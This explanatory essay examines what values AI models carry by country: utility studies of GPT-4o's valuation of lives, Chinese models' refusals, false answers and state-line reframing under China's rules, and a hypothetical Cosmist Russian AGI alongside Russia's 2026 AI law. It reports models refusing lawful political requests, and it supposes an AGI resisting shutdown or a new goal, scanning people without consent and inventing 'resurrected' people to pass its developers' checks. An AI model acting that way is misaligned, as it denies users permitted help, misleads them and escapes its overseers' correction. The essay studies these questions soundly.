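GPT-4o, an American model, is the best-known counterexample to the idea that models favor the country they were built in. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave it pairs of outcomes involving the lives of different numbers of people from different countries, and asked which it preferred. They found that it valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

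These ratios come from a statistical model, since GPT-4o never stated them. The researchers gave each outcome a score, called a utility, and allowed for random variation. If two outcomes have similar utilities, GPT-4o often switches between them, and if the gap is large it nearly always picks the same one. For each country, the team then fitted a curve for the utility of N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

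The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the ratio is *e* raised to the difference between their *b* values divided by *a*. A moderate difference in utility can therefore produce a large ratio. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a ratio of about ten to one, and doubling the difference gives about a hundred to one.

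Critics doubted that such a ratio describes how a model would act. When one of them reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. A comment on *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a forum post about similar tests, quotes Mazeika as saying that the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment setting.

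The preferences a model shows in a questionnaire may also have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first measured which outcomes models preferred, then made outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a named country depend on a model's success at a task. It reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that GPT-4o did not rank Americans first, but not that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

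### Where models from rival countries agree

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of 23 models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, across 500 outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. More capable models had more similar utilities. The researchers suspect overlapping pretraining data is the cause. When they plotted models by their utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, the models clustered together, in line with earlier reports that models lean left.

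Newer models show a similar pattern on other subjects. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reports results from the blogger Arctotherium, who applied much the same method to models from 2025. The tests covered race, sex, religion and immigration status, but not nationality. On race, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was almost indistinguishable from the American GPT-5. DeepSeek was also the only model to rank native-born Americans above the various groups of immigrants, which is hard to explain as Chinese nationalism. The clearest exception to the common pattern on race and sex was an American model, Grok 4 Fast, which valued the groups about equally. Arctotherium believes that xAI did this deliberately.

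Surveys of opinion and culture give similar results. *Same question, different history* (2026) lists earlier studies in which models' answers to international surveys leaned towards American and European positions, and in which models used Western reference points even when people addressed them in other languages. In one comparison mentioned earlier, Chinese models matched American culture more closely than American models did.

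These similarities are compatible with the differences that Buyl and colleagues found. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag before comparing regions, which removes whatever the models have in common. The policy proposals in *Utility Engineering* were all about the United States, and the Chinese government has little reason to enforce an official position on US policy. A Chinese model could agree with American models about the American death penalty and still describe a Hong Kong activist less warmly than they do. Models may therefore share much of their general outlook and diverge on the subjects that matter most to particular governments, though no single study has tested both parts of this claim on the same models.

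### How far to trust the measurements

Political questionnaires are a poor guide to what a model will say in ordinary use. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) points out that the tests have biases and that users rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of answers. Buyl and colleagues avoid much of this problem because their first request is one that a user might make. They tested several wordings with 200 names from their list, but ran the full experiment only with the wording that produced the fewest invalid answers.

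Bladon and Bent tried three other wordings on Qwen and Mistral. The direction of the bias stayed the same each time, but its size varied by about 30%. Mazeika and colleagues changed the phrasing, labels and language of their questions for GPT-4o and its smaller version, and the utilities hardly changed. This suggests the overall ranking is stable, but a model can rank very different outcomes consistently, such as a small gift and an asteroid strike, and still be inconsistent about Japanese and American lives.

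A particular weakness of the test based on political figures is that each model grades its own descriptions. If a Chinese model treats harsh language about dissidents as normal, it might label its own harsh description of one "neutral", and the score would not show the slant. Buyl and colleagues considered using one model to grade every description, but that model's ideology would have influenced all the results. Having every model grade every description would have cost too much, but several outside graders, human or AI, could have checked a sample at a modest cost.

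Translation complicates any comparison between languages. Buyl and colleagues translated only a short prompt, but they found that answers in Chinese and Arabic were more positive overall, and they could not tell whether this reflected real approval or a habit of politeness in the language. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate whole scenarios, with the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. That style could prompt a model to answer as state media would, although the shift towards China in the Chinese versions was not statistically distinguishable from the shift in the pretrained models.

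Every study tests only a few models per country, so one company's decisions can look like a national trait. The finding that Arab models differ most from the rest depends on two models, one of which is among the smallest in the study. The test of international incidents includes only one French model, which often declined to pick either answer in English, so its score there is unreliable.

The models tested are also old or small. Bladon and Bent used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, small enough to fit on a single graphics card, and several of them date from 2023 or 2024. The gaps between countries' models may have narrowed since then if Mazeika and colleagues are right that more capable models have more similar values. But the gaps may have widened if post-training creates most of them, because developers now rely more on post-training.

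## What has China's rule on "core socialist values" done to Chinese models?

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". These are twelve values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. Most governments could endorse much of that list, and values such as harmony would be hard to test for in a chatbot.

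The same article specifically bans AI from producing content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", in the translation Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu use in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. It also bans content that harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability.

Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the company Baichuan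 stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive content.

### How the rule becomes a test

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, but officials can use it when they assess a filing, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it.

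The standard covers most of the ways values enter a model. Besides screening their training text, developers must teach their raters the relevant laws and test the raters before they start work. A second person must approve every rating that concerns safety. Developers can also train the model on their bank of test questions and test it again after each update. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the bank must hold at least 2,000 questions.

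A model passes only if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of 31 listed risks. Some of these risks, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, would be familiar to regulators anywhere, while others reflect China's own political restrictions. The 90% threshold applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that answers frankly.

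Developers also can't comply by refusing every sensitive question. Under the 2025 standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others. The 2024 document went further and told developers to check what users type so that they could guide the model towards "positive" content.

It is harder to know how closely companies follow these requirements. The 2025 standard's English translators doubt that China can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The models' behaviour is better evidence of how closely companies comply.

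### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. The questions covered subjects the government was known to have censored, such as protests and dissidents, and some that people in China can discuss openly. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

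Some of the answers were worse than a refusal, because an ordinary user might recognise a refusal as censorship but would have no reason to doubt a false answer stated confidently. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

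Besides regulation, another possible explanation is that Chinese models learn from a censored internet and so may know less about these subjects. Pan and Xu found two reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. Asking in English instead of Chinese made much less difference than switching between Chinese and American models. And on 30 less sensitive topics, the gap between the two groups was far smaller, which would be odd if Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general.

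They also point out that ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This may mean that the Measures increased refusals, but they warn that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference instead. GLM 5.2, a 2026 model from the same family, is also unusually willing to discuss subjects that other Chinese models avoid, so the difference may have more to do with the developer than with the date.

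### The same request in different cities

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems by comparing a model with itself. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests covered 18 topics, and each appeared in versions that differed only in the place. For instance, a request about pension reform was set in Chengdu and Xi'an, in Paris and Toulouse, or in the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate.

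They also varied what the citizen wanted. Half of the requests were for help organising other people, for example through a petition, boycott or strike, and the other half were for help writing an opinion piece alone. Within each half, some citizens supported the government's policy and others opposed it.

The researchers sent these requests in English to ten models: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies, and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, Moonshot's model, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada, but when the request was set in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

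Whether a request involved organising also affected refusals more than whether it criticised the government. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests for help with an opinion piece and 60% of requests for help organising. Refusals rose even when the citizen supported the government, from 24% for an article to 54% for a campaign. For citizens who opposed the government, they rose from 42% to 66%. China's internet censors make a similar distinction between criticism and organising.

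As a check, the team included non-political activities such as a charity book drive. The models refused to help organise these only about 8 percentage points more often than they refused to help with a similar task done alone. Their caution therefore seems specific to political organising, although four models are too few to be sure of the difference.

The averages hide large differences between companies.

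| Model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Change in refusals for organising, compared with opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

All four models were much more restrictive about China, but DeepSeek refused nearly every political request set there, whether it was to organise a strike or to write an article. Doubao, made by ByteDance, was cautious about politics in every country. If all four companies were applying the same detailed instructions from the state, their models would probably be more alike. The differences fit better with each company guessing what the regulator will punish.

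Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to label each request as organising or not, without carrying it out. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen correctly labelled 95% of the critical opinion pieces as involving no organising, so they could tell the difference even where they ignored it. Doubao often refused even to label requests that involved political organising in China.

When the team repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from 62 points to 18, while the effect of organising hardly changed. About 22% of political answers in Chinese were half-answers, which offered some help but hedged it heavily, compared with 2% in English. If half-answers count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grows to 32 points. Counting only outright refusals therefore underestimates how much Chinese models restrict Chinese speakers.

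These findings don't isolate the effect of regulation, as Liu and colleagues stress. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, design and developers' choices, as well as in the law that applies to them. The comparison between cities shows that a model treats China differently, but it doesn't establish the cause.

The American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere, although their developers don't answer to the Chinese regulator. They may have learned this caution from text about China, or their developers may have trained them to be cautious when users could be arrested. Either cause could also explain part of the much larger gap in Chinese models.

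### When models answer with the official version

A model that does answer may still follow the government's line. Taiwan is an obvious test, since Beijing claims the island but Taiwan governs itself. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged that Taiwan governs itself, wasn't evasive, and didn't use Beijing's stock phrases, such as "inalienable part".

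GPT-5.2 scored 10 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, and Qwen3 Max scored 0 in both. DeepSeek's chat model scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, Kimi K2.5 scored 2 and 1, and an older Qwen model scored 3 and 2. Ko suspects that Chinese developers deliberately aim propaganda at English speakers.

Ten questions are weak evidence for that conclusion. For Qwen and Kimi, the difference between languages is a single answer. The Chinese questions were also in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led models to draw on Taiwanese sources. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring himself, and his test gives higher scores for agreeing with Taipei's position. But a neutral judge would probably still see a large difference between a score of 10 and a score of 0.

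In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts making well-documented claims critical of China, such as that it has detained Uyghurs en masse in Xinjiang. They also asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics. They then compared the share of responses in each group that stated the claim at full strength.

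| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 points |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | None (rose 13 points) |

GLM 5.2 wrote these posts more readily than OpenAI's model did, even though its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company under the same law as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The test was run only in English and through an international service, so GLM may behave differently for users in China. But the result shows that being made in China doesn't by itself make a model avoid criticizing China in every setting.

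Some evidence suggests that Chinese models are shifting from refusing to answer political questions to giving the official version. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers showed the models 200 politically relevant pictures and, in some trials, gave only the name of a person or event. They used two AI judges to look for answers that advanced the Chinese government's account. One such answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

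Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, the share of answers of this kind rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, then 21.4% and 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% in the first generation to 4.6% in the fourth. Newer models also praised the government's position more openly. One would expect this pattern if developers were responding to a standard that penalises both unacceptable answers and unnecessary refusals, but the study did not examine how Alibaba trained the models.

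Part of the rise may be due to better image recognition. Models gave the official version mainly when they recognised the subject of a picture, and newer models are probably better at that. The four models also differ in size and design. Whether an answer advances an official narrative is partly a matter of opinion, and the three human experts who checked a sample often disagreed. The AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than reported.

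The difference between countries is less certain here than the trend within Qwen. Chinese models gave the official version in 12.9% of trials and the other two models in 4.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference was much larger for sensitive pictures than for harmless ones.

### Is the restriction in the service or in the weights?

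Filters explain some of what Chinese models leave out. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China-critical claims before Kimi could answer. Kimi wrote the requested post for 24% of these prompts, compared with 88% for uncontroversial claims. If it had also written all the blocked posts, its rate would have been about 52%, so the filter accounts for less than half of the gap.

The study of image models provides more direct evidence, since it used only publicly downloadable weights and the official version of events still appeared. It also cites an earlier investigation, *R1dacted*, which traced censorship in DeepSeek's R1 to the weights as well as the online service. According to Ko, researchers found that R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it.

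Further training may be able to remove a restriction in a model's weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new model answered these questions and performed about as well as the original on tests of reasoning and mathematics. If that is right, the censorship was fairly separate from the model's general abilities.

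This kind of retraining works best on problems the developer knows about. Perplexity could list the subjects that R1 avoided and train on those. Listing every slightly slanted description of a photograph would be harder, so models that reframe a subject may be harder to correct than models that refuse to discuss it. Perplexity also needed the weights, which DeepSeek had published. If a government kept its AGI's weights secret, outsiders could not retrain it.

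### An ideology or a list of forbidden subjects?

Most of this evidence looks more like a list of things to avoid saying than a set of beliefs about how society should work. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen helped with nearly nine in ten of the foreign requests, whereas a model that believed in order and disapproved of protest should object to strikes in Paris as well as in Chengdu. The Chinese models also showed no sign of favoring dictatorship. When Liu and colleagues asked for help with projects such as rigging elections and censoring the press, the Chinese models refused 89% of the requests, about the same share as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

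The refusal to help the government's own supporters is harder to interpret. A model that was simply loyal to the Party would presumably help organise a rally in its favour, but one that had fully absorbed the Party's outlook might refuse, because the Party distrusts any movement it does not control. The refusal could also come from the company's caution rather than any belief of the model's, which seems likelier given how much the four companies' models differ.

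The answers Chinese models do give are better evidence of something like an ideology than their refusals. A list of forbidden subjects would not explain the warmth that Buyl and colleagues found towards figures associated with state stability, or Qwen's preference for an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name. The newer image models defend official positions instead of avoiding them. These tendencies go beyond censorship, but they are uneven, and Qwen's preference almost disappeared when it had to give reasons first.

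China's rule has probably done much more to control what models say about China than to give them a general socialist outlook. Regulators can check whether an answer about Taiwan is acceptable, but they have no comparable test for whether a model would apply socialist values to problems outside the question bank, and an AGI would face many of those.

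## What is Cosmism, and could it guide a Russian AGI project?

Cosmism is a loose Russian current of thought that began in the late 19th century with Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who believed that humanity had a duty to bring every dead person back to life. Later thinkers added the settlement of space and a theory of how human thought changes the planet. Cosmism would give an AGI a purpose, whereas China's rule mostly restricts what developers' models may do.

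These thinkers never formed a movement. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Soviet intellectuals grouped them under the name "Russian Cosmism" in the 1970s, long after their deaths. Anyone who wanted to base an AGI on Cosmism would therefore first have to choose which Cosmist to follow. Cosmism differed from official communism, but it attracted some senior military and political figures, including a general who ran a secret unit that studied military uses of the paranormal.

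### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov argued that everyone owes their life to their parents, who owed theirs to their own parents, and so on back to the first humans. He considered death the greatest evil, so he thought people could adequately repay this debt only by bringing their ancestors back to life. He called this the "common task" of all mankind. The Latecomer's *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay that quotes at length from the English translation of his work, shows that he saw it as a Christian duty. In his view, living people were God's instruments, and "The Creator restores the world through us".

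Fedorov expected scientists to one day find the exact atoms that had made up each dead person and put them back together, though he never described the machinery. He was more specific about some of the other technology, such as huge energy towers in the Pamir Mountains that would control the weather and let people pilot the Earth through the universe like a ship. The resurrected would need food and somewhere to live, so humanity would have to settle other worlds, and "the solar system must be transformed into a controlled economic entity". He also wanted public museums and libraries to make the people of the past real to the living and to spread word of the task.

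Humanity fails at this task if even one person remains dead. The task includes Russia's enemies, so a French soldier who died on the retreat from Moscow in 1812 has the same claim to resurrection as the Russian who shot him. The goal is therefore not nationalist, and the nationalism comes from the belief that Russia has a special part to play. In *The ‘Dark Enlightenment’ as a Bridge Between the US and Russia*, the historian Laruelle (2025) explains the Cosmist argument that Russia will make the great advances, such as travel between planets, thanks to its Orthodox faith.

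### Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a deaf boy from the provinces who educated himself in Moscow's libraries, became the best-known advocate of settling space. In 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's gain in speed to the fuel it burns. People often describe him as Fedorov's student, but The Latecomer mentions Tsiolkovsky's claim that the two never discussed space travel.

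Tsiolkovsky's ethics were very different from Fedorov's. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he argued that every atom can feel, so the best universe is one in which atoms belong only to happy, advanced beings. He expected such beings to spread from planet to planet and painlessly eliminate life forms that suffer. In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, Genovese likens these arguments to a recent proposal that a wealthy elite raise its own intelligence through eugenics.

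Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a founder of geochemistry, studied the biosphere, the part of the Earth that living things occupy and change. He believed that humanity had become a geological force and that the biosphere was turning into a "noosphere", a planet shaped above all by human thought. In an essay published in English in 1945, he wrote that democratic ideals are in tune with this process, a point his modern admirers in Russia rarely stress.

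An AGI that followed Fedorov would make resurrecting the dead its first priority, while one that followed Tsiolkovsky might conclude that most wild animals would be better off not existing. Vernadsky's noosphere offers much less guidance because it describes a stage in the planet's history without specifying what anyone should do next. An AGI could claim to be promoting it while doing almost anything.

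### What an AI would do with Fedorov's goal

Suppose a developer trained an AGI to treat Fedorov's task as its highest goal, and the system took the task literally.

The Latecomer cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Roughly 8 billion are alive, so a Cosmist AGI would have about 109 billion to resurrect. To finish in a thousand years, it would have to revive about 300,000 people a day, a little below the number of babies now born worldwide each day.

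Every death would add another person to resurrect, so the AGI would try to prevent deaths. When it failed, it would try to preserve anything that might later help it restore the person. That could mean scanning everyone's brain and genome, recording their lives in detail and forbidding cremation, whether or not people agreed.

Fedorov's method wouldn't work as he described it, because the same atom can be part of many people over time. A carbon atom from a medieval farmer may since have been part of several other people, and the AGI could not return it to all of them. It would have to rebuild people from information, and for most of history there is almost none. Nobody recorded a typical farmer's memories, or even his face. The AGI might search for traces indefinitely, or it might invent a plausible farmer and count him as resurrected. If its developers judged success by whether revived people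 seemed authentic, they would be training it to invent people convincingly.

Housing and feeding fourteen times today's population would also require energy and raw materials from beyond the Earth, as Fedorov foresaw. Nearly any other use of those resources would delay the task. Switching the AGI off or giving it a new goal would also delay the task, so the AGI would have a reason to resist both.

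Many people would object to the goal of resurrecting everyone. Someone who had chosen to die would have no right to stay dead. Survivors of a massacre would have to share the world with the people who had ordered it. Buddhists who hope to escape the cycle of rebirth would get an endless life instead. Many Christians, Jews and Muslims believe that only God can raise the dead, and the Orthodox theologian Georges Florovsky argued in the 1930s that Fedorov had replaced divine grace with human technique.

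Parents might be the largest group opposed to a Cosmist AGI. Fedorov expected people to stop having children and put that energy into resurrecting their ancestors. Each new child would use resources that could have gone to resurrecting the dead, so an AGI faithful to his ideas might discourage births. Few governments would accept that, least of all Russia's, which is trying to raise the country's birth rate.

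Environmentalists would have reason to worry too. Fedorov believed that nature existed for conscious beings to master and that the universe beyond Earth was lifeless. His task therefore gives no reason to spare a forest, or life on other planets if it exists.

All of this assumes that a very powerful system puts the task above everything else. A developer could instead include a few of Fedorov's ideas among a chatbot's principles. The chatbot might praise medical research and space exploration, encourage people to learn about their ancestors, and otherwise behave like its competitors.

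### Why Russia might choose Cosmism

People close to the Russian state have proposed Cosmism as a national ideology before. In 1994, Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council and a former director of the KGB's analytical department, suggested it as the basis of "Russia's national identity". The Soviet Union had collapsed less than three years earlier. Cosmism was home-grown and at least as ambitious as communism, and its supporters could credit it with inspiring the Soviet space programme.

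Its main promoter since then has been the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012. The Conversation describes a group of about 50 academics, politicians, clerics, businesspeople and former officers, with some funding from Russia's presidential administration. The club combines modern technology with religious conservatism in what it calls "technocratic traditionalism". This lets it claim Soviet industrial power and the tsars' Orthodox faith as parts of one Russian tradition. Its president, the writer Alexander Prokhanov, speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism". The club wants an authoritarian state and a collectivist economy to direct scientific progress, and offers this to the world as an alternative to Western development.

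These ideas have reached senior officials. In 2019, Prokhanov presented a film about Russia's scientific and spiritual mission at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. That year, Valery Zorkin, the president of the Constitutional Court, quoted an advocate of Cosmism in a speech and suggested that the Russian people's common destiny should extend to "universal salvation". His speech shows that a Russian official can mention Cosmism in public without seeming eccentric, but it was not a statement of policy.

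Cosmism also suits AGI better than most ideologies do. A government can promote patriotism without any new technology, but it cannot resurrect anyone, so most of Fedorov's admirers have had to treat his task as a metaphor. An AGI that did the work of thousands of scientists might turn parts of that task, such as longer lives and settlements in space, into research programmes. A developer who trains a model on written principles could also fit the task on one page, and only the few people in charge of the project would need to agree to it.

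But neither Rubanov nor the Izborsky Club proposed making Fedorov's task the goal of an AGI. The businessman Konstantin Malofeyev came closer by promoting Cosmism and Russian AI at the same event. In June 2025, his Tsargrad Institute held a two-day forum in Moscow about Russia's future, where Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov appeared. The first panel, "Russian Cosmism and the Race to Mars", featured Elon Musk's father, Errol, and the science-fiction writer Sergei Pereslegin, who presented space as a place for Russia to conquer and inhabit. Laruelle nevertheless concludes that the forum had no panel devoted to Cosmism itself, presumably because she thinks this one used little more than the name. She considers the event a successful publicity stunt, and it borrowed at least as much from Silicon Valley as from Fedorov.

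In his own speech at the forum, Malofeyev called for a "good Russian robot" whose language model would be based on the Bible, medieval Russian chronicles, the Domostroi and authors including the poet Pushkin, the chemist Mendeleev and Dugin. In December 2025 he published another list, which Goble (2025) reports in *Russian AI Must Be Based on Radically Conservative Russian Texts, Malofeyev Says*. It included the Gospels, the novelist Dostoevsky, the anti-communist philosopher Ivan Ilyin and Konstantin Pobedonostsev, who opposed liberal reform under the last tsars. Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky do not appear among Malofeyev's choices in either report.

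Prokhanov's own circle is not united behind AI either. In an interview published on December 3, 2026, in Prokhanov's newspaper, *Zavtra*, the historian Vardan Bagdasaryan says that artificial intelligence doesn't exist and that the term wrongly attributes a human quality to a machine (Bagdasaryan and Goncharov, 2026, *Опасная метафора*, "A dangerous metaphor"). He believes that people are deteriorating morally, socially and intellectually while technology advances, and he accuses Silicon Valley of declaring the human project finished. The Izborsky Club's journal drew a similar contrast in 2020 between Cosmism, as a quest to make humanity more spiritual, and the Western hope of merging people with machines. People who think this way might accept a machine that helped to raise the dead, but they would probably not let it decide humanity's purpose.

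### What Russia's AI law requires

The Russian state has begun to define the values it wants in AI, and Cosmism is not obviously among them. On July 26, 2026, Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, the country's first dedicated law on AI. A draft published in March would have regulated the whole field. Lawyers, businesses and even government-related organisations criticised it heavily, and a narrower bill replaced it in June (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*).

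The law applies to "large foundation models", which it defines as programs that match or exceed the results of human intellectual work, handle many different tasks, serve as a basis for other software and have at least 1 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In practice this covers ordinary chatbots, though it sounds like a definition of AGI. The Association of European Businesses' legal briefing *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Some models with more than 1 billion parameters are small enough to run on a user's own computer.

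Developers can seek one of two statuses for a model, "sovereign" or "national". *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, sets out the differences.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company under Russian control | The same |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage | The developer sets and changes the model's essential characteristics |
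| Further condition | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | The components used have open-source licences |
| Data and answers | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Values | Must conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

Russian control means that the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship commands more than 50% of the votes in the company. This ownership rule may matter more than the rule about values, which covers what a model says. It affects who can give the model's developer orders, which is closer to what allegiance requires.

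In return, developers get state support and a role in drafting AI ethics rules. They may also train on copyrighted works that are lawfully obtained or freely accessible. The government can reserve sensitive uses, such as its own information systems, for sovereign and national models, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

The law's general provisions took effect on September 1, 2026, and the obligations on developers of sovereign and national models follow on March 1, 2027. Legal summaries differ on when the two categories themselves take effect. Pepeliaev Group also gives March 2027, while the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) applies that date only to developers' obligations and some other rules. If the government reserves a sector for domestic models, organisations there may keep using their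 existing models until September 1, 2032, provided that they were already using them on March 1, 2027, and the data stays in Russia.

### How Russia plans to test for values

The law requires a values check but leaves the procedure to the government. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe a plan, reported by the newspaper Vedomosti in August, that the Ministry of Digital Development is drafting with the FSB, Russia's main security service, and FSTEC, which handles export controls and technical security. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then test the model's answers and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. The check would be voluntary, but developers who passed would gain access to state support and government contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и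 нравственность* (2026).

None of this was in force by early October. On October 9, the presidential official Tatyana Matveeva said the detailed rules on cultural and spiritual values were still being prepared, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported.

Officials plan to work with industry to turn the traditional values named in a November 2022 presidential decree into a set of test questions. These values include life, dignity, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. None of them requires conquering death or settling space. The closest to Fedorov's ideas is historical memory and the continuity between generations, but a model could satisfy that by speaking respectfully of veterans.

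A Cosmist model could probably pass such a test if it talked about ancestors, collective effort and the spirit. A model that followed Fedorov literally would have more trouble, because his task is similar in tone to the state's list but would lead to opposite advice on some questions. If asked whether a young couple should have children, the model might recommend that they work on resurrecting their grandparents instead. If asked about service to the Fatherland, it might answer that the dead of every country have an equal claim.

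The values are also so vague that a tester could read almost anything into them. Chinese developers can infer what is acceptable from their regulators' long record of censorship decisions, but Russian laboratories would have to decide for themselves which answers about divorce, for instance, violate the value of a strong family. Two laboratories could easily disagree, and a cautious developer might train its model to say very little about divorce.

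### What officials and churchmen want from AI

Interfax quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying of the law, "It was important for us to give Russian AI its own color." His stated aim was partly practical, since he said this would encourage people to use Russian AI in critically important fields.

Others at the Kremlin speak more openly about ideology. Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that in early November 2026, Alexander Zhuravsky, deputy head of the presidential directorate for public projects, said that Russia needed a sovereign, "nationally oriented" AI that matched its traditional values, and that the law should guarantee this. Putin had signed a law with such a requirement more than three months earlier, which suggests that Zhuravsky considered it inadequate.

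On December 2, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that the state should build the ideology it wants to promote into AI (Vedomosti, *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать*, 2026). Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) adds that he wanted this done quickly and said that over half of Russian AI users depend on foreign models. His call is the clearest official support for the idea that a Russian AGI should carry state doctrine, but his figure suggests that the state is far from achieving this even with chatbots.

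Rapoport's argument would apply to any ideology the Kremlin adopted, including Cosmism. But most Russians would find Cosmism strange, so a state that wants AI to win over its own citizens has little reason to choose it over patriotism and family, which are easier to promote.

Patriarch Kirill, the leader of the Russian Orthodox Church, has so far warned about AI more often than he has proposed building it. Goble reports that Kirill thinks AI "removes a sense of responsibility" from people who use it without understanding where its answers come from. Malofeyev quotes this warning to support his own plan, which also includes an internet agency modelled on America's National Security Agency and China's internet regulator.

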